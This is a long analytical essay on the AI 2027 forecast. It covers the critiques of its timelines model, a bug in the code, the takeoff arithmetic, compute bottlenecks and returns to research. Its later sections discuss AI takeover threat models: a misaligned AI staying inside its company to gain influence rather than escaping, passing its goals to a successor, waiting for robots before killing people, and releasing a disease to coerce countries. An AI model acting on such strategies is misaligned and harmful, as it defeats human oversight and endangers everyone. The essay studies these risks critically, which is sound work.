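Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling on the curve depends on how capable the AI is. If today's time horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the curve would need one more doubling, which would take five months and make the forecast that much later.

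This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the superexponential forecast still depends mostly on two numbers, the 4.5 months and the 10%. The first is a compromise between trends that disagree, and the second came from intuition. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, an AI would reach Lifland's ten years in the middle of 2029 instead of the spring of 2028. The April model treated the 10% as certain. Lifland added uncertainty about it in May, which moved the median by only about a month because some simulations sped up faster and others more slowly.

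titotal found that two accelerating curves fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other was still at a few months. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that METR's data were weak evidence for any particular shape of curve.

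The theoretical arguments remained, but titotal thought they were thin. One of them was wrong. The forecasters had written that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this made the real trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that releasing models sooner would, if anything, make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument.

Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland later expanded on this, arguing that long projects all depend on the same few abilities, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that gets better at these improves at all long tasks at once. titotal expected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of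 short ones.

By December, the AI Futures Project relied most on an argument that the original forecast had only half endorsed, in a footnote. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth in the time horizon must become faster than exponential at some point, so Lifland and Kokotajlo thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

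The argument is convincing about the end of the curve but is little help in forecasting the next two or three years. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, but the April model started it at 15-minute tasks. He also estimated how much easier doublings become as tasks get longer, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates meant that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last for tasks between hours and weeks long, and about 30% easier for tasks between weeks and years long. By these estimates, the April curve sped up too quickly at first and too slowly later.

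### The bug that moved the date by nine months

titotal also ran the simulation backwards to see what it implied about the past. For 2022 it gave a progress multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

titotal blamed the equation. Lifland later traced the problem to a bug in how the code raised the multiplier between the present, when it was about 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

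√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this only with the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the actual speed-up:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the years before a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug made the median about nine months later, and the corrected version matched the past much better. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under its scheme to reward useful criticism.

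### The unused benchmark curve and the wrong graph

Other complaints were about how the team had presented its work. A good part of the write-up was about the RE-Bench curve, but titotal did not find the curve in the code. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. titotal at first accused the team of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed the ranges, but it basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose and dropped it from its next model.

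The most embarrassing problem was a graph on the story's website that showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the model. He had drawn a simplified version to fit the story and had run out of time to replace it. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, which fitted the curve badly.

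This mattered because the authors had tested the forecast by comparing new models with the graph, whose curve the forecast had not produced. When OpenAI released new models that spring, Alexander wrote that their time horizons "land on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo called the data consistent with the superexponential prediction, but added that it was "way too early to call".

While preparing their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that another bug had kept the curve from matching its caption. They apologised, and in December 2025 they replaced the graph with one that included a real model trajectory. They also argued that the mistake had worked against them. The published curve was higher during 2025 than the model's typical path to March 2027, so the same new results would have looked even better beside the real forecast. This is a fair point, but they also accepted that the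 results were mostly evidence about how fast time horizons were doubling at the time, while people were arguing about the superexponential part.

### How much of the forecast survived

Only one of titotal's criticisms, the one that exposed the bug, directly changed the date. The wrong graph and the unused RE-Bench curve made the forecast look more rigorous than it was, but correcting them did not change any median. The date could have moved by years if the authors had accepted the criticism of the superexponential curve, but they became more confident in the curve.

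Johnson's suggestions changed the forecast more than titotal's. Together, the corrections moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. About 18 of those 27 months came from the May revision, which was finished before titotal published anything, and the other nine came from the bug. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

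The AI Futures Project called changes of this size normal in a young field, but the corrections almost doubled the model's predicted wait for a superhuman coder, from 28 months in the April 2025 version to 55 months. None of the corrections depended on AI developments since April.

The errors affected Lifland's overall forecast much less. He had already placed his median in 2030 because he suspected that the models were missing something, and the corrected time-horizon model still gave a slightly earlier date. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of signs that AI tools could slow programmers down.

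titotal's deeper objection was to publishing such a model at all. In physics, titotal wrote, people want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before they make decisions with it, and some readers were making life decisions because of AI 2027. titotal offered no alternative forecast and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who decides to go to law school is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless within a few years, whether or not they put a number on it. He preferred a flawed model plus judgement to judgement alone.

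The corrections partly support each of them. Outsiders could find the errors because the team had published its code and offered to pay for criticism. A forecast based only on intuition can't be checked this way. But the warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" did not appear on its page until December 2025, the month the team replaced the whole model.

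## From superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year

The 2025 corrections all concerned how long it would take to develop a superhuman coder. The race ending also depends on very rapid progress after that, because OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence nine months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended this pace in their April 2025 takeoff forecast. They estimated how long each later milestone would take, and their median for the total time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year.

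They also assumed that OpenBrain would get no more computing power for training along the way. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but better chips take a long time to produce in large numbers, so a takeoff this fast would have to come mostly from software.

Each step needed two estimates: how long people would take to reach the next milestone without help from AI, and the progress multiplier from the AIs that OpenBrain has by then.

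### How long people would need on their own

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's hypothetical, OpenBrain has built a superhuman coder but forbids its researchers to use it. The company also hires no one and buys no more chips. To guess how long its staff would need to build a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack.

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Chance | Human-only time |
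|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is already a superhuman AI researcher | 15% | None |
| Skills it could learn in new training environments, at no greater computing cost | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that would take much more computing power to train | 30% | 5 years |
| An ability that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from few examples | 30% | 5 years |

Apart from the 15% chance that the step takes no time, they guessed a median of four years, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10. They expected years instead of decades because AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous ten years. They also thought most barriers big enough to stop a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have stopped the superhuman coder too.

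For the later steps, they assumed that every doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies the value of an AI's work by the same amount. They guessed that it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and five more to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. Going from the median to the best therefore takes 1.5 times as much total effort. A superintelligent AI researcher is two more gaps of that size above the best, so OpenBrain has to multiply its total effort by 1.5 twice more:

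15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

This figure is sensitive to the five-year guess. If the first stretch takes ten years, the same sum gives 60 years instead of 19.

The last step, to superintelligence, is about one and a half times as big as the one before. Most of it comes from measuring the AI against the best people in a whole field rather than in one company. The rest, about half a jump, comes from extending its skill from AI research to every other kind of mental work. The same calculation gives about 80 years for this step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which draws the inputs from wide ranges, gave a median of 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million. They thought the upper figure was probably too high, but found it conceivable that gains from better software alone would nearly stop before anyone reached superintelligence.

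### How much faster AI would make the work

The three steps add up to 118 years of human research. To fit them into one year, the forecast needs progress multipliers far larger than any company had achieved in 2025: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 is a guess about how far plentiful coding can make up for scarce chips. A company could give all its chips to its best team, which would no longer leave them idle while writing code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2 times), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times), and test more things in each run (1.1 to 1.5 times). But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Together these guesses gave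 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

When they used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417. They decided that this "feels too high" and used surveys instead.

One of the survey methods began by asking six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power. They calculated that if OpenBrain's staff thought thirty times faster but had the same chips, progress would be about seven times faster. They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then reduced the estimate to 26 times faster to account for lack of diversity.

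The other method used interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They had estimated how much faster AI would advance if every colleague had thirty AI copies working at thirty times the speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to count only software progress and again multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gave a speedup of 24 times.

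The authors were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but the methods are not independent because both use the factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best.

The higher multipliers are also based on the same eight people's answers. Their median answer was that research taste alone makes a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, so its multiplier is 10 × 25, or 250. For superintelligence, the authors multiplied that by eight to get 2,000.

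### The sum that gives the end of 2027

The multiplier rises during each step, because OpenBrain's AIs keep improving between milestones. Suppose people would need H years for a step, and the multiplier grows exponentially from m₀ to m₁ as the work advances. The step then takes:

H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀) years

For the first step, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The table shows the results for all three steps, first with these multipliers and then with each one halved.

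| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Time needed | With multipliers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 7.1 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 months | 20.5 months |

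Counting from mid-March 2027, OpenBrain gets a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and a superintelligence in January 2028. These dates are within about a month of those in the scenario's "race" ending. If the multipliers are halved, superintelligence arrives in November 2028.

The first step accounts for only 4 of the 118 years the work would take humans alone, but it takes almost half the calendar time because AI helps least at the start. The date also depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 5 throughout, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years, and superintelligence would arrive in 2050.

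Kokotajlo and Lifland's published median, April 2028, is a little later than this sum. Their simulation drew each step's human-only time from a range, and a step can run much further over its median than under it, so the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians. Their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They set the story's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast, and found those dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

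Even this wide range leaves out half of the uncertainty, because the authors did not have time to vary the multipliers. Every run used 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. AI 2027 separately warns that events could go about five times faster or slower, a margin that does cover multipliers wrong by that much. Applied to the sum above, that margin gives a takeoff of between two months and a little over four years.

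FutureSearch also made estimates for the first two steps. For the second step, its forecasters thought people would need 11.5 years, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected it to take a year of calendar time instead of less than four months, so they must have expected much less help from AI.

### The parts of research that stay slow

Steve Newman, a software engineer, admired the forecast but found it hard to accept so many guesses, each depending on the last. His essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) takes its title from a rule in computing, under which a job can never go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. AI research includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. Newman called a multiplier of 2,000 "pricing to perfection", because even a small task that stayed slow would prevent it.

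Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this in the forecast. They argued that even if running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, research can still go much more than twice as fast if AI chooses much better experiments. Newman replied that this works only if good choices can make up for every slow task, and that choosing well is an advanced skill that AIs would probably learn late.

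Newman withdrew part of the objection in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the milestones already account for slow tasks, because an AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it beats people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research. Newman accepted this, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. In Greenblatt's view, a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. Newman thought he might now expect longer human-only times. Each extra human-only year in the first step delays superintelligence by about five weeks, so even doubling the four years would delay it by less than five months. A lower multiplier could delay it much more.

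### More researchers on the same chips

A reader told Newman that he had said surprisingly little about computing power. A billion fast copies of the best researchers could make progress in pure mathematics just by thinking, but AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. In the takeoff forecast, the number of chips stays the same however many AI researchers share them.

Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, applied it to AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). On one setting of the formula, even an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Davidson was presenting the case for a bottleneck without endorsing it. If this limit holds,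 the first step of the takeoff is unchanged, since progress is only 25 times faster by the end of it, but the later steps become much slower. The whole takeoff then lasts about four years instead of ten months, and superintelligence arrives in 2031.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that extra coders soon run short of chips, but they expect AIs to get around this with better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If an AI chooses experiments that teach five times as much, OpenBrain learns five times as much from the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed the best possible taste was at least a thousand times better than the best human's, mainly because they saw no sign of gains levelling off among top researchers, whom companies pay enormous salaries. The lack of levelling off is some evidence that AIs could do better than people, but it is weak evidence for a factor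 of a thousand. Lifland told AXRP that how quickly AIs gain research taste is the most important input to a very fast takeoff, and that essentially nobody had studied it in public.

In May 2025 Greenblatt, with Lifland's help, offered a different argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compared three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

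| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | No better than today's median | Today's mixture | All close to today's best |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers think fifty times faster than people. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, however many chips it has. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has roughly the same labour advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp. If losing that much labour would greatly slow a company, a proportional increase should help it a lot, unless there is something special about the present amount of labour. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp was a speed-up of about 20 times.

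Greenblatt considered several reasons why the comparison might not be symmetrical. A week may be too short to start anything, while a year is not. Adding workers also helps less and less, so he made SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller but AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. AI research might also resemble farming a fixed amount of land, where losing water can ruin most of a harvest but having a hundred times more adds almost nothing. Greenblatt doubted this, because the computing power available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and was still useful.

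A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations* replied that the scarce input had always been the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best models, not raw computing power. The reader said this number had not grown, because the models had grown along with computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips had become much cheaper relative to researchers, so they could estimate how readily companies replaced one with the other, which is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra research labour can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, progress eventually stalls without more chips, unless new ideas get easier to find over time, which they thought fairly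 implausible.

When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. When they counted experiments near the size of the best models, it was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This means their count of large experiments never changes, and they warned that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

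The disagreement is therefore about how much a company can learn from small experiments. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so if small experiments are enough, a company in a takeoff can run more experiments as well as use more AI researchers. But better software doesn't let researchers run more tests if they must always test ideas on something close to the best current model.

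Two studies suggest that algorithmic progress depends heavily on computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to individual inventions, and attributes 88% of the estimated total to two of them: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get bigger, so much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from having more chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested AI 2027's takeoff against past inventions and found that the ones that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check.

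This is a serious problem for a forecast that assumes fixed computing power for training. But companies may have found inventions that suit large training runs because they were planning larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that, with a fixed supply of chips, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Nobody has tried this with a leading company's resources.

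In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson named training time as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, along with limited chips, because each new generation could take months to train. But the last step in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation takes less than two months. In the story, OpenBrain mostly avoids the delay by continuing to train its existing AI instead of starting again.

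### Diminishing returns

Even with enough chips, researchers find the easy improvements first. The usual measure of this is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If doubling the effort makes software four times as good, r is 2. Once AIs do the research, better software also means more research, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

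Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses imply an r of about 4, which is much higher than most other estimates. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by spring 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research may need inputs besides researchers, such as equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland understood them to put r near or below 1, which would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

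Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the others were measuring the wrong thing. Most estimates of r are based on how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old AI, but new algorithms can also do things that old ones could never do with any amount of computing power. They compared the old algorithms to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not reach the level of the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. This is a good reason to think the usual method underestimates r, but it doesn't show that the right number is 4.

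The forecast includes a more cautious case, in which people need ten years instead of five to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one. This lowers r to about 2.3. The second step then takes 60 human-only years, as above, and the third takes about 560 by the same method. Even if the first step still takes four years and all the multipliers stay the same, the takeoff lasts 2.3 years and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029.

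Later estimates are lower still. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, game-playing AI and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later review, gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. The margins of error included values below 1. Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields.

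Ho and Whitfill then allowed for a limited supply of chips. AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on people. In a simple economic model, doubling only the labour raises total research effort by about 26%, and r falls by two-thirds. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, too low for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill didn't treat this as the final answer. They wanted companies or funders to run experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discovered.

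The most recent estimate is close to the dividing line. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to people will hold up the research. It must also get more work out of each chip, or there will be too few AI workers to do the tasks it has mastered. Past progress on the first seemed fast enough, with returns of 3.45. Returns on the second were 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if those shortages matter.

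None of these figures translates directly into a date. If r is just above 1, progress will speed up eventually, but this could take many years. A quick takeoff is still possible with r below 1 if the first AI researchers are very productive and superintelligence is not far beyond them. Greenblatt expected that if automated researchers made research more than 20 times faster, they would produce at least three years' worth of ordinary AI progress in one year, even with diminishing returns. That may not be enough to reach superintelligence. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, humans working without AI would need another 114 years to get there from the superhuman AI researcher.

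### Learning about everything else

Kokotajlo and Lifland counted the move from AI research to all other mental work, such as law, medicine and politics, as only half a jump. Newman thought each field might need its own training data and its own ways of judging work, probably with help from human experts. An AI can check in seconds whether a program runs, but it might have to wait months to learn whether a business plan worked.

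Lifland gave two reasons for expecting a smaller problem. An AI that could manage long and varied research projects would have general skills that transfer to other work, and an AI that learned from far fewer examples than today's models could pick up a new field quickly. He admitted that the forecast had not justified this properly "because we didn't get around to it."

Later reviews leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the need for data varies greatly between fields, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that self-improvement could stall if people and AIs can't produce good enough feedback at the required pace.

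Unlike the other delays, waiting for real-world results can't be shortened by faster thinking. If an AI needs a year of results from hospitals or markets before it can beat the best people there, that wait delays superintelligence by a full year, even with a multiplier of 2,000. The forecast allows less than two months for the entire last step.

Lifland came to expect a slower takeoff. In the AXRP interview, his median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Part of the difference is that an automated coder is a weaker AI than a superhuman coder, and by then the team had also replaced the April forecast with the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model. He thought the length of the takeoff was closely tied to its start date. If automating coding takes longer than expected, each gain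 in ability probably requires more research and chips than expected, and so will later gains. Someone who delays their forecast for the superhuman coder by three years should therefore usually delay their forecast for superintelligence by more than three.

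## From superintelligence to takeover: why the story waits until 2030

The race ending requires more than a superintelligence. The AI must be misaligned, and OpenBrain must keep using it. The AI must also gain influence over government and industry, and robots must become able to do the physical work that now depends on people. No other AI or state can be strong enough to stop it. AI 2027 argues for each of these steps, but mostly in a few paragraphs and without a model like the ones behind its dates for superintelligence.

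### Whether the AI is misaligned

Lifland told AXRP that when the team began the project, their median view was already that the AI would be misaligned, and that such views are hard to change. He said he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement on the goals Agent-3 might develop, is the closest the team came to a forecast. Goals are hard to predict because training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. The supplement describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always putting the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they later put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right" had worked equally well in training, so the scores could not show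 which goal the network had learned.

Three of the authors estimated how likely Agent-3 was to have each kind of goal.

| What Agent-3 might want | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| To do what its developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| To score well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
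| Things that helped it succeed in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas from science fiction or its own moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each figure is the chance that a goal would feature prominently in a true account of how Agent-3 behaves. An AI can have several goals at once, so each column adds up to at least 250%. No row gives the chance of misalignment, because an AI might mostly follow its written rules and also want power. All three authors thought it at least 80% likely that the AI would have different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that follows its humanitarian mission when the mission is unambiguous and maximises profit the rest of the time.

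The authors disagreed a lot about what an AI would want. Kokotajlo thought an AI that wants high scores was ten times as likely as Larsen did. For Agent-4, they chose the fifth row and had it value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake. Lifland thought the team had given that exact outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, but he wasn't sure he remembered correctly.

The race ending does not depend on that exact outcome, since an AI with many other goals would also find power useful. But it does depend on Agent-4 giving a more capable AI the goals it intends, which Agent-4's own makers failed to do. Lifland accepted that if this is hard for people, it is probably hard for AIs too. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people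 to instil different ones. If Agent-4 failed anyway, Agent-5 would have goals that suited neither Agent-4 nor humanity, so people would not obviously be better off.

### Whether people give it control

OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because the evidence against it is inconclusive and China is close behind. Congress and the courts do not step in. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

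Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company than to try to escape. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the AIs still inside them. The more it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. An AI that stays can become the company's main adviser. Within months the company may let it make nearly all the strategic decisions, because it makes them better than people do. Officials who see others getting more done with the AI will then feel pressure to use it too.

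Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected no such takeover. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published twelve days after AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that people adopt technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that had tested well but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

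If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, generals would not spend hours a day with a superintelligence in the month it first appeared. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published that summer by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study said they used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospital.

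The reply also pointed out that the story needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The companies face few regulations that would slow them down, and they already use their own latest models. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI every day or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, which AI 2027 had not expected until late 2026.

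This is a good answer on how fast people start using AI, but a weaker one on how fast they stop checking its advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment, while the officials in the race ending approve almost everything Agent-5 recommends. Neither side had much evidence about how fast people would stop checking, because nobody had yet used an AI whose advice was reliably better than the best human advice.

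### How fast robots could replace human labour

In 2028 the AIs need people to build things. Displaced workers move to the special economic zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, much as car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to supply its own energy and raw materials.

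The AI Futures Project based the zones' doubling time of about a year on a few comparisons. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in under ten. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, so the group thinks sophisticated robots might eventually do the same.

Economic growth in the story speeds up overall by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times, which would cut a twenty-year doubling time to between seven and eight months. The table shows how much an economy would grow at each speed in the eighteen months between the end of 2028 and the killing in mid-2030.

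| Speed of growth | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world economy | 20 years | 5% |
| A country growing very fast | 10 years | 11% |
| The robot economy without outside trade | 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 32 times today's growth | 7.6 months | 5 times |
| Robots that multiply like insects | 1 month | 260,000 times |

These figures make the story's last eighteen months look rushed. At the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. If that rate also doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The later robots would have to be far more productive than the first million, or the doubling time would have to fall quickly towards the value in the bottom row.

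The car factory is also a generous comparison, because it does not make the steel, machine tools, computer chips and electricity it uses. A robot economy that no longer needs people has to reproduce all of those industries, and the slowest one limits the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of driverless cars also suggests slower progress. Each round of improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand that driving, so the process took more than two decades.

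The AI Futures Project answered the point about driverless cars by noting that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than people do, and better AI will need fewer. Faster learning would not remove the need to build factories, however, and the group accepted that industry faces more barriers than office work, especially where it means building robots and refitting factories. It did not think these barriers were insurmountable for a superintelligence that could help with the engineering and the paperwork. One barrier remains in AI 2027, where new medicines in 2028 still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

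If the robot economy doubled every three years instead of every year, it would take until mid-2033 to grow as much as it would have by mid-2030 in the story. This would delay the killing by three years but would not necessarily give people a better chance to prevent it, because in the story they have lost control by the end of 2027, before the zones exist.

### Why the AI waits

AXRP's host asked Lifland why an AI so much better than people at everything would need more than two years to act. Lifland gave the story's own reason, that the AI loses little by waiting until it can survive without human workers. But he admitted it was slightly odd for the AI to be certain that people won't try to take back control and not yet certain that it could manage without them. "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing," he said. Much less analysis therefore supports the story's 2030 date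 than its 2027 date.

An AI might act sooner if it worried that a rare disaster, such as an asteroid or a solar flare, could hit before it was ready. Some people also argue that it would hurry because every year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of its reach. The authors were not persuaded, since those galaxies are a tiny fraction of the ones it could still reach.

An AI willing to depend on people for a while would not have to wait for the robots. Lifland described another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI releases a deadly disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. He thought perhaps the strongest reason for an AI to risk an early escape was that it might be unable to pass its goals on to the model that will replace it, so its position would only get worse.

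The wait would be longer if factories were slower or if a government refused to set up the zones. AI 2027 assumes that neither the United States nor China would refuse, because each would fear that the other's robots were about to outnumber its own.

### Whether defences would improve too

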